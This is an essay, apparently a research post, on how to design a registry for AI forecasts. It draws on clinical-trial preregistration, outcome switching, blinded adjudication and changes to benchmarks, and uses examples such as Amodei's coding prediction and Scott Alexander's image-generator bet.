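This entry would have failed by about 40 percentage points, according to Redwood Research's estimate. It would also have shown how far Anthropic had moved from the baseline in seven months, which a score of "false" alone does not show.

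### AGI as the hard case

With AGI, almost every element is in dispute, which makes a forecast hard to interpret even before anyone tries to resolve it. Suppose Ana thinks AI is 80 percent likely to meet a loose definition by 2030 and 20 percent likely to meet a strict one. If she thinks the adjudicator is equally likely to use either definition, her honest answer is 50 percent. That number partly reflects her uncertainty about the adjudicator, and a reader can't separate that uncertainty from her view of AI.

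Two founders of Google DeepMind have made predictions about AGI using different definitions. Shane Legg provisionally gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning roughly an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do ("Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", Digg, November 2026). Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities ("'It's Soon'", The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Legg's date looks earlier, but the two may agree completely about the technology, because Hassabis has set a higher cutoff.

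Neither definition includes a measurement. To apply Legg's, somebody would have to choose the tasks and decide how many failures still count as typical. Under Hassabis's, a single missing ability would refute the claim, so a critic could always look for another one.

Hassabis has also proposed asking whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is closer to a test because it has a clear domain and a known right answer. But a forecast that such a system will succeed by 2030 could fail merely because nobody tried to build one. A registry should therefore have separate questions for whether anyone will run the test by the deadline and whether the system will succeed if they do. The entry must also specify how much prompting is allowed, since a researcher who knows the theory could easily give it away in the hints.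 Even if the system succeeded without such help, that would show scientific originality but not whether the same system could run an office.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher on jessicata's list, gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. He defined it as AI that can replace a human, for less money, in "the power-weighted majority of human jobs". Unlike most definitions, this one includes both a cost limit and a cutoff. But no one publishes figures on how much power each job carries, so two careful adjudicators could weight the same jobs differently and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

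One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk avoided defining AGI by asking when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm that it exists. This is easy to resolve, since he either affirms it or doesn't. But forecasters also have to predict his standards, his willingness to make a public statement and whether he will still be alive to make it. A bet on jessicata's list similarly depends on whether the mathematician Daniel Litt says, on 31 December 2030, that AI has generated any interesting mathematics research.

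A definition must also specify whether unreleased systems count. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warns that scoring this prediction from public evidence could be delayed if companies don't release their strongest systems. Limiting an entry to public systems avoids the delay, but the outcome then depends on release decisions as well as capability.

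### Precision and relevance

Many people would object that such precise predictions answer questions nobody asked, and the code example supports their objection. People cared about Amodei's prediction because they wanted to know whether programmers would lose their jobs, or whether AI would soon speed up its own development. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really did write 90 percent of code, it would make engineers less than twice as productive. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, but this doesn't show that they were getting eight times as much done.

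Better measures tend to be harder to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Hours are easy to count, but an agent can work for hours without producing anything useful. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. That estimate is much closer to what people want to know, but someone has to judge who is leading. Employment matters most to the public, but it also depends on interest rates and hiring fashions.

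The objection is right about single questions, but it doesn't justify vague ones. Nobody can use the prediction "AI will transform programming" to judge whether the forecaster understood what was coming, even though it sounds more relevant than a count of merged lines of code.

One reply is to ask a cluster of related questions. Amodei described most of such a cluster in the interview with Patel, as a series of stages. AI first writes 90 percent of the code, then all of it. Next it does 90 percent of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks. Finally, demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent. Amodei complained that people had mistaken the first stage for the last. That mistake would have been hard to make if the record had listed each of the five stages separately in March 2025.

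A forecaster who predicts each stage in a cluster separately could claim three successes for one development, because AI that reaches the third stage has nearly always passed the first two. The registry should instead ask which stage AI will have reached by the deadline and have the forecaster divide 100 percent among the answers. The cluster then counts as one prediction in the denominator. If demand for engineers might collapse for reasons unrelated to the earlier stages, that stage should have its own entry.

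A registry can also keep the question people care about and have a panel of experts resolve it. This works where competent judges mostly agree, for example on whether a proof is correct. It works badly for AGI, because experts looking at the same systems in early 2026 reached opposite conclusions, so the verdict might well depend on who was on the panel. Choosing the members and giving them a written definition in advance reduces this problem, but requires the registry to write much of the definition it hoped to avoid.

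For AGI, scoring several definitions side by side is more promising. Ana could give separate probabilities for Legg's, Critch's and Hassabis's definitions, all for the end of 2030. Readers interested in jobs could then use a different number from readers interested in science. The registry can also check that her probabilities are consistent. Her probability for Hassabis's definition must not exceed her probability for Legg's, because a system with the full range of human abilities can do what people typically do. She might later advertise only the definition that came true, so the registry should always publish the results together. Each definition still needs its own test and cutoff, and if the registry can't write them for a definition, it should label that prediction unscorable.

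### A checklist and a specimen

Universities give researchers checklists for registering trials, and some of the advice transfers directly. UCSF requires each outcome to be a single variable with a single unit, and CU Anschutz's *Tip of the Week* (2020) tells researchers to describe what they are measuring, not why. Before accepting a prediction, the registry's staff could ask:

- Does the entry make one claim? If it contains "and", does it need splitting?
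- Is there a probability, or a range with a stated chance of containing the answer?
- Which test, and which version of it?
- How many attempts, which tools and how much money may the system use?
- Do internal systems count, and must one system do everything?
- What exact number separates true from false?
- Does the deadline apply to the event or to its publication?
- Who will publish the deciding figure, and what happens if they don't?
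- What does the forecaster control or stand to gain?
- Which part of the original claim does this entry fail to capture?

Staff can then invent three results close to the cutoff and ask two people who haven't spoken to the forecaster to resolve the prediction for each one. If the two disagree, the wording needs more work.

The example below applies the checklist to software engineering from start to finish, a later stage in Amodei's series. Ana, her probability and the test are invented.

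| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecaster and interest | Ana, independent researcher; owns no shares in AI companies |
| Entry date | 15 January 2027 |
| Claim | A public AI system will complete at least 90 percent of a set of software tasks from start to finish |
| Probability | 35 percent |
| Test | 200 tasks, drawn at random by the registry from requests that users of ten named open-source projects file in October 2027 |
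| Metric | Percentage of tasks for which the project's maintainers accept the system's work without a person editing it |
| Limits | One attempt per task; web search allowed; at most $50 of computing per task |
| Systems that count | Any single system on public sale on 1 November 2027; no combining of results from different systems |
| Cutoff | 180 of the 200 tasks |
| Deadline | Systems must submit all work by 30 November 2027; maintainers must decide by 31 January 2028 |
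| Deciding source | The registry's published table of maintainers' decisions |
| Fallback | If maintainers leave any task undecided, three engineers named in the entry review it by 31 March 2028 |
| Baseline | The best system's score on a trial run of 200 tasks in January 2027 |
| Linked entries | Share of merged code that AI writes; number of software engineers employed in the United States |
| Not captured | Deciding what software to build; work on private code; whether companies hire fewer engineers |

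## Locking the entry and tracking later changes

A clear entry is of little use if its author can change it without telling readers. Outcome switching means replacing, dropping or redefining an outcome named in advance without disclosing the change. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) lists the forms it takes in medicine, and each has a counterpart in predictions about AI.

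| Change | In a trial | In a prediction about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The registered primary outcome is missing from the paper | A company makes ten forecasts for the year and reviews eight of them |
| Addition | The paper has a primary outcome that nobody registered | A leader says "as I predicted" about a breakthrough that no entry mentions |
| Promotion | A secondary outcome becomes the primary one | A passing remark that came true becomes "my main forecast" |
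| Demotion | The primary outcome becomes a secondary one | A headline forecast that failed becomes "just an illustration" |
| New time point | A result planned for 24 hours after treatment appears at one hour | "By the end of 2026" becomes "in the next year or two" |
| New definition | The outcome keeps its name but has different criteria | "The code" becomes "the code at Anthropic" |
| New measurement | Investigators use a different questionnaire | The forecaster cites an easier version of the benchmark |

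A new definition is the hardest change to spot because the outcome's name stays the same. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 study that reanalysed one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition, the treatment appeared to cut the odds of bleeding by 77 percent, which looked like strong evidence that it worked. Under another, the reduction was 6 percent, which chance could easily explain. The study showed how much the choice of definition could change the result, but it didn't show that the original team had picked a convenient one.

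### How often trials change their outcomes

*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) checked every version of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials. German university medical centres had completed these trials between 2009 and 2017, and the results had been published. The study compared the primary outcome in the registry when the first patient joined, when the trial ended, when the paper appeared, and in the latest version of the entry. For a random sample of 292 trials, it also compared the latest entry with the paper.

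They classed a change as major if the investigators had added or dropped a primary outcome or exchanged it with a secondary one. Changes to the timing, measurement or level of detail were minor. In the sample of 292 trials:

- 161 (55 percent) changed a primary outcome in some way after the trial started.
- 67 (23 percent) made a major change.
- 120 (41 percent) had a paper that differed from the latest registry entry.
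- 41 (14 percent) had changes that showed only in the registry's version history, because the latest entry matched the paper. Thirteen of these trials had made major changes.

Only 2 of the 161 papers disclosed the change. One said that some of the primary outcomes would appear in a separate paper, and the other called its new outcome a "more sensitive and direct measurement".

Anyone who compared the 41 papers with the registry's current page would have found nothing wrong. Investigators can even edit an entry after publishing their results, and in 8 percent of the full set of 1,746 trials they changed the registered primary outcome then.

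The 55 percent figure includes harmless clarifications, such as changing "seizure rate" to "seizure rate as recorded by family members", so it is not a rate of misconduct. Trials with industry sponsors changed their registered outcomes much more often than others (47 percent compared with 14 percent), but Holst and colleagues suggest that this could reflect better upkeep of the entries. A prediction registry therefore shouldn't treat a large number of declared amendments as a sign of dishonesty.

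Prieto and colleagues cite a systematic review of 27 studies in which the median rate of mismatch between registered and published primary outcomes was 31 percent. The median was 41 percent in studies that looked specifically at outcomes registered in advance. Many such studies compared each paper with only one version of its registry entry, so they could have missed changes like those in the 41 German trials.

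It is less clear how often the changes favour statistically significant results. In one 2009 study that Prieto and colleagues cite, 19 of the 23 discrepancies that could be assessed did so. But *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) found this in only 6 of 16 cases. It identified switched outcomes in 23 of 101 trials, and none of the 23 papers mentioned the switch. Because motives are hard to establish afterwards, a registry should record every change automatically, whether or not anyone finds it suspicious.

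### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Preserving an entry achieves little if it was vague to begin with. Economics offers some of the best evidence, because some researchers there register little more than the fact that a trial will take place, while others attach a plan for analysing the data. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They then estimated how much more likely a statistically significant result was to be published than an insignificant one:

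| Trials | Advantage of significant results |
|---|---|
| Not registered in advance | 1.67 times as likely |
| Registered in advance | 1.65 times as likely |
| Registered without an analysis plan | 2.09 times as likely |
| Registered with an analysis plan | 1.38 times as likely |

Registration alone made almost no difference, but trials with a plan showed much less bias. Among results close to the significance threshold, the share just on the favourable side was also about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a plan. Brodeur and colleagues reached the same two conclusions in their 2024 published version.

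Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, so the comparison can't prove that the plans reduced the bias. The study also used a lenient definition of registration that counted any trial registered before its end date. Only 29 papers met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began.

Results from psychology are less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had just as many positive results, and their effects were no smaller. They did have larger samples, and their authors more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Preregistration may therefore help researchers design better studies even where it doesn't stop selective reporting.

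In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. In one comparison that van den Akker and colleagues cite, 44 percent of registered reports had positive results, against 96 percent of ordinary papers. The comparison did not match papers by topic, so part of the gap may come from differences in the questions studied.

Like a study registered without an analysis plan, a dated social media post about AI shows when someone made a prediction but leaves them free to decide later what they meant. The closest equivalent to a registered report is an entry that the registry's staff test for ambiguity before accepting it. They should finish that review before locking the text.

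In the programme for the Royal Society meeting *The promises and pitfalls of preregistration*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky raises a more basic objection. He argues that the order of events matters only as a proxy for whether researchers developed a theory independently of the data. A computer model built by someone who has never seen the data passes that test no matter when they built it. This argument has less force for forecasts about AI. Forecasters follow the news and can rarely show that they hadn't heard the result, so a date is usually the only practical proof that they made the forecast without knowing it.

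### Keeping every version and explaining each change

ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of its entries, but Holst and colleagues found that such histories were hard to reach and read. A prediction registry should show the original wording next to the current wording on the entry's main page, with the differences highlighted. It should also prominently label any change to the outcome, population, cutoff or deadline.

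Each saved version should contain the whole entry. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 38 preregistration plans in psychology. For two studies, Claesen's team couldn't work out the final plan because the original researchers had left several versions and partial updates.

Medical researchers can make changes to a trial if they declare them. Under CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for randomised trials, they should report any changes made to the outcome measures after the trial began, "with reasons". The ICMJE also expects them to explain changes to the registration when they publish. For changes to the statistical analysis, Prieto and colleagues recommend disclosing whether the investigators had already seen the results for each treatment group.

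Researchers often ignore such rules. Claesen and colleagues were able to compare 27 studies with their plans in detail. Two followed the plan completely, one disclosed every deviation, and the other 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. Disclosure can be very simple, though. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake, and said so in the paper.

A registry can enforce the rule by blocking any change until the forecaster fills in an amendment form. The form should record the old and new wording, the reason for the change, who requested it, and what anyone already knew about the likely outcome.

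Ana's entry from the previous section depends on 200 software tasks from ten open-source projects in October 2027. If one project closes in June 2027, the registry can draw the tasks from the other nine. Nobody has seen the tasks yet, so Ana has little opportunity to bias the result. But if in December, when early results suggest a score of about 175, she asks to lower the cutoff from 180 to 170, the registry should refuse and score the original question. The lower cutoff would make it a new question, and she would already have good reason to expect to get it right.

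The test can also change without any action by the forecaster. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, had a major update in July 2025 that changed most of its tasks. A forecast made that January and a score published that December could therefore refer to quite different tests with the same name. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) guarded against this for Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, by specifying that only the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper would count, even if the benchmark's creators later replaced some of them.

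### New probabilities and new questions

When Ana changes only her probability, the registry adds a new dated forecast. Suppose she raises her estimate from 35 percent in January 2027 to 60 percent in August, after a strong new model comes out. The registry keeps and scores both forecasts. If it scored only the latest one, she could wait until the result was almost certain, enter 99 percent and appear to have foreseen it.

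She also can't withdraw the January forecast. She can say she no longer believes it, as she did in August by entering a new forecast, but the January number shows how well she could predict the result nine months before the test. Anyone comparing her with another forecaster should use forecasts from about the same date, since people who answer later usually know more.

The survey that Binksmith and colleagues ran for the website AI Digest shows why the date of each forecast matters. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. That score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median from those who answered afterwards was somewhat too high. The median for the whole group was 40 percent, very close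 to the final score of 40.7, partly because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high.

The organisers also updated some background figures several weeks after the survey opened. On a benchmark of programming problems, some forecasters reasoned from a current best score of 55 percent and others from about 71 percent. A registry should therefore link each forecast to the version of the question the forecaster saw, including any background information.

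### When OpenAI stopped grading persuasion

Some questions can no longer be answered when a company stops publishing the measurement they depend on. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded the risk in each from low to critical.

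Forecasters used these grades as outcomes. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, opened on 4 December 2024. It asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system that scored high or above on persuasion before safety measures. At one point, the forecast from 11 participants was 52 percent. The median answer to the same question in the AI Digest survey was 40 percent.

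On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracked a risk only if it met five criteria, one of which was severity. Harm counted as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

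Critics objected to the decision itself. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even moved persuasion to the framework's new list of risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

By the standards of clinical trials, this was a declared amendment, not outcome switching. OpenAI announced and dated the change, gave reasons, and had made no forecast of its own on the question. But the change left no outcome to check other people's forecasts against, and Epoch AI lists the final result as "N/A (Category removed)".

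OpenAI also changed the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues said that this question would resolve as ambiguous too, because the new framework tracked the risk differently, but in the final results it resolved as yes. The new framework still had a high threshold for biological and chemical threats, with a definition close to the old one, so an adjudicator could reasonably connect the two. Persuasion had no successor in the new framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does list "harmful manipulation" among its risks, but a grade for that wouldn't necessarily mean the same as one for persuasion.

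The persuasion question needed a fallback, such as having three named experts apply the original definition to OpenAI's most capable public model if the company stopped grading persuasion. The registry would have to save its own copy of that definition, since companies revise their web pages. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such revisions, recorded that OpenAI had removed the April 2025 framework from the featured resources on its safety page. ConductAtlas (2026) shows both versions with their dates.

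Another option is to ask two questions: whether OpenAI will still be grading persuasion at the end of 2025 and, if so, whether the grade will be high. The first would have resolved as no, so the forecasters would have received at least one score.

Questions that can't be answered should still count toward the total, under their own label. If companies tended to stop measuring a risk just before the results became embarrassing, the questions that disappeared would mostly be ones about to resolve as yes, and forecasters who had warned about those risks would lose credit for being right. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion to avoid reporting a high grade, but a registry that publishes the number of unanswerable questions and who ended each measurement lets readers check for this pattern across companies.

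### Sealed entries

Some forecasters have good reasons not to publish a prediction immediately. An employee of an AI company may have seen results from an unreleased model, or a security researcher may expect a particular kind of attack and not want to publicize it. A sealed entry keeps the text secret until a set date and proves that the text existed when the entry was sealed.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes two preregistration websites, OSF and AsPredicted, where scientists can file a dated research plan and keep it private. Readers have to trust the website's records. A forecaster can reduce the need for trust with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters.

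1. Ana writes the complete entry, including her probability and the resolution criteria.
2. Her computer generates a long random string, which she adds to the end of the text.
3. She runs the text and the random string together through the hash function. In symbols, h = H(text + random string), where h is the hash.
4. She sends the hash to the registry, which publishes it with her name, the date and the date on which she must open the entry.
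5. On that date, she publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the result matches the published hash.

If Ana changes even a comma, the hash will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Without the random string, someone who suspected that her entry used standard wording could try every probability from 0 to 100 percent and see which one produced the published hash.

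The registry's operators could still falsify the date, so they should also publish each day's hashes somewhere they don't control, such as a newspaper or another institution's archive.

A hash proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Ana could seal one entry giving an event a 95 percent chance and another giving it a 5 percent chance, then reveal only the more accurate one. With ten yes-or-no questions, she could seal a separate set of answers for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. She could then reveal only the set that got all ten right, with a genuine hash proving that she had written it in advance.

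Two rules prevent this. The registry numbers every sealed entry and publishes each forecaster's total, so readers can see that Ana has sealed 1,024 sets of answers. It also requires her to open all of them on the agreed date and gives the worst possible score to any that stay closed. Across all 1,024 sets, her answers would be no more accurate than coin tosses, with exactly half of them right.

Both rules depend on knowing who the forecasters are, because Ana could otherwise open 1,024 accounts. The registry should check identities and count entries by employer as well as by person, because a company could have ten employees seal ten different answers. If the question isn't sensitive, a simpler safeguard is to publish the question and seal only the probability, so that contradictory entries on the same question are easy to spot.

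Outsiders can't point out ambiguities in a sealed entry, so one or two staff members could review the wording in confidence before Ana seals it. An independent trustee could also keep a copy in case she loses the random string or refuses to open the entry. Ana would have to trust these people not to leak her forecast, but they couldn't alter it undetected, because the new text wouldn't match the hash.

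## Deciding what happened

After the deadline, somebody has to compare the locked entry with the evidence and decide whether the prediction came true. For AI predictions, that person is often the forecaster. Amodei judged his own forecast about code, and the State of AI Report grades its own predictions every year.

Forecasters sometimes judge their own predictions too harshly. In mid-2026 Ajeya Cotra decided that events had refuted her January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She explains in *Hurtling through 2026* that the case turned out to be more ambiguous when she looked more closely. If the forecaster is the only judge, readers can't tell whether a verdict is fair, too harsh or too generous.

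### How trials judge outcomes

Deciding whether a patient has died takes almost no judgement, but deciding whether a wound has healed takes a lot. A doctor who knows that a patient received the new treatment, and hopes it works, may judge the wound healed when a neutral observer would not. Many trials therefore use blinded assessors, who don't know which treatment each patient received.

Some trials also use an independent endpoint committee. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials* reports that doctors at each hospital typically judge the outcome first, then send brain scans, video or records to a central team of experts. The experts' verdict usually replaces the doctors' in the analysis. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* notes that US and European regulators consider central review particularly valuable when doctors know who got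 the treatment, or when the outcome is complex or subjective.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured how much blinding the assessors affects a trial's results. It covered 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had both judged the same yes-or-no outcome, and compared the two odds ratios from each trial. An odds ratio here is the odds of a bad result with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better.

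On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 57 percent). For example, if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of failure by 20 percent (a ratio of 0.80), unblinded assessors would typically find a cut of about 49 percent (a ratio of 0.51).

Errors on a small share of patients were enough to produce this bias. The blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78 percent of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3 percent would have removed the difference between their results. The errors mattered because they tended to favor the treatment. Unblinded assessors recorded 35 percent fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but only 18 percent fewer in the comparison groups.

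A year later, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) did the same for outcomes that assessors rate on a scale, such as the severity of wrinkles. Across 16 trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68 percent, though the confidence interval ran from 14 to 230 percent.

Most of these trials had subjective outcomes, so the figures are probably too high for trials in general. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three reviews covering 83 trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors and found an average exaggeration of 14 percent. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible average effect in research that pooled objective and subjective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related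 harms* found no difference in drug side effects between trials with blinded assessors and trials with unblinded ones.

A central committee may also add little if the local doctors are already blinded and well trained, as in the stroke-prevention trial of 4,881 patients that *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* describes. Independent judging matters most when the outcome is open to interpretation and the judge knows which answer somebody wants, as is the case for many AI predictions.

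### A procedure for AI predictions

A registry could resolve each entry in six steps:

1. **Freeze the evidence.** At the deadline, staff save dated copies of the deciding source and any fallback. Whoever assembles the file should not have seen the forecasts. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, point out that a blinded committee can still be misled by a summary that an unblinded researcher wrote.
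2. **Hide the forecasters.** Adjudicators see the claim, the resolution criteria and the evidence, but no names or probabilities.
3. **Have two adjudicators decide separately.** Neither has forecast the question or has a financial interest in the answer.
4. **Send disagreements to a third.** The third adjudicator gets the same file and isn't told how the others voted.
5. **Publish the reasons.** The registry posts the verdict, each adjudicator's explanation and the evidence file.
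6. **Allow appeals for 30 days.** Anyone can argue that the file left out evidence from before the deadline, or that the adjudicators misapplied the written rules. Three new adjudicators make the final decision.

Ana's entry on software tasks shows how adjudicators might disagree. It resolves as true if project maintainers accept at least 180 of 200 pieces of work, each "without a person editing it". Suppose they accept 181, two of them after correcting a spelling mistake. One adjudicator counts 181 and resolves the entry as true, while the other counts 179 and resolves it as false. The third has to decide whether fixing a spelling mistake counts as editing, and the published reasons then guide adjudicators who face the same problem later.

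*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) calculates how the number of judges affects the error rate. Suppose each judge wrongly says "yes" in 10 percent of the cases where the answer is no, and their errors are independent. A majority of three will then be wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent. If the three always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10 percent. Using more than three judges generally adds little.

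They also warn against sending a committee only the cases that local doctors have already marked as events, because the committee then cannot find events the doctors missed. A registry would make the same mistake if its staff closed apparent failures themselves and sent only apparent successes to adjudicators.

Blinding removes less bias from judging predictions than from clinical trials, where an assessor who doesn't know which patients got the drug can't favour it. Even if adjudicators aren't told who made a prediction, they can see that "yes" means AI advanced quickly, and may want that to be true or false. They may also recognise who made a famous claim, since anyone who follows AI will associate "90 percent of the code" with Amodei. Registries should therefore pair adjudicators who have different expectations about AI and publish how often each one rules "yes".

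They can also leave adjudicators less to interpret. In 2014, Kahan and colleagues described a blood transfusion trial in which everyone in a hospital had to know which treatment its patients received. The investigators stopped counting symptoms such as vomiting blood as evidence of further bleeding, and counted only bleeding that doctors had seen during an internal examination or operation.

### The image-generator bet

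In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to follow complex instructions within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out, and when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it was liable to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

Alexander sets out the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge. They also agreed that robots could stand in for people, because some models refused to draw humans.

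| Date | Model | Prompts judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to outside graders |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2, according to the same graders |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3, according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 according to Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge asked his staff to grade the images. They accepted a cat in a top hat, but they found no clear bell on a llama's tail and said a basketball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

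The terms were far more precise than those of most AI predictions, yet Alexander and the graders disagreed about the same images. Alexander, who stood to win, counted three successes and the graders counted one, as one might expect from the medical evidence. Even the final verdict took some interpretation. Gwern was willing to call the 2025 basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, although Alexander would have won without that judgment.

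Gwern also knew who had bet on which side. A registry could have shown the images to people who had never heard of the bet, asked them to list the objects, positions and colours, and compared their lists with the prompts.

The bet also led to a dispute on prediction markets, where people trade on the answers to questions. One question was whether AI would meet the bet's terms by the end of 2023. Chen would decide the answer, so traders were forecasting his strictness as well as the technology. They put the chance that he would say yes at 62 percent. When his team found only two correct prompts, commenters were outraged and one insulted him.

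Some people also lost track of who the judge was. The official judge was Gwern, but in late 2024 the post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* said that Chen seemed to be the judge and might not find the basketball red enough.

### When the benchmark changes or runs out

A careful panel can't fix a faulty measurement. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best 2025 score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, was 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts. The question resolved at 1.13, but the forecast may have been less accurate than this suggests. According to Epoch AI, the score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better.

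Leaving out two tasks can change the highest possible average score. The survey's background material gives estimates of the highest possible score on each task, which range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. The highest possible average on the other five tasks could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing.

On OSWorld, the benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Epoch AI first reported a best score of 66.3 percent and later changed it to 72.6. The median forecast was 60, so the change doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6 after the results had been published. About a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so a system's score could change even if nobody altered the benchmark. A registry needs a rule for late corrections. It could accept any correction to a pre-deadline measurement that appears before the appeal period ends, and record later corrections in a note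 without changing the forecasters' scores.

On FrontierMath, the starting score of about 24 percent came from OpenAI and the final score of 40.7 percent came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's best result for the starting model, o3, was about 18.7 percent, so by its tests the gain was 22 points, not 17.

METR's "time horizon" has been even harder to use. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts an AI system will succeed half the time. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated its estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. A prediction that GPT-5's horizon would exceed three hours would have resolved as false under the old estimate and true under the new one.

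METR recalculated only 14 of its 33 earlier estimates, partly because some models were no longer publicly available. It shows both versions on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an adjudicator can still look up the version named in an entry.

The new version soon had too few difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. This makes the results very imprecise. Cotra had forecast a best time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40. In March, when she was working at METR, her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval contains her entire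 range, so a similarly imprecise measurement in December could not have shown whether her forecast was too low, too high or about right.

The choice of tasks also affects the time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the set, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

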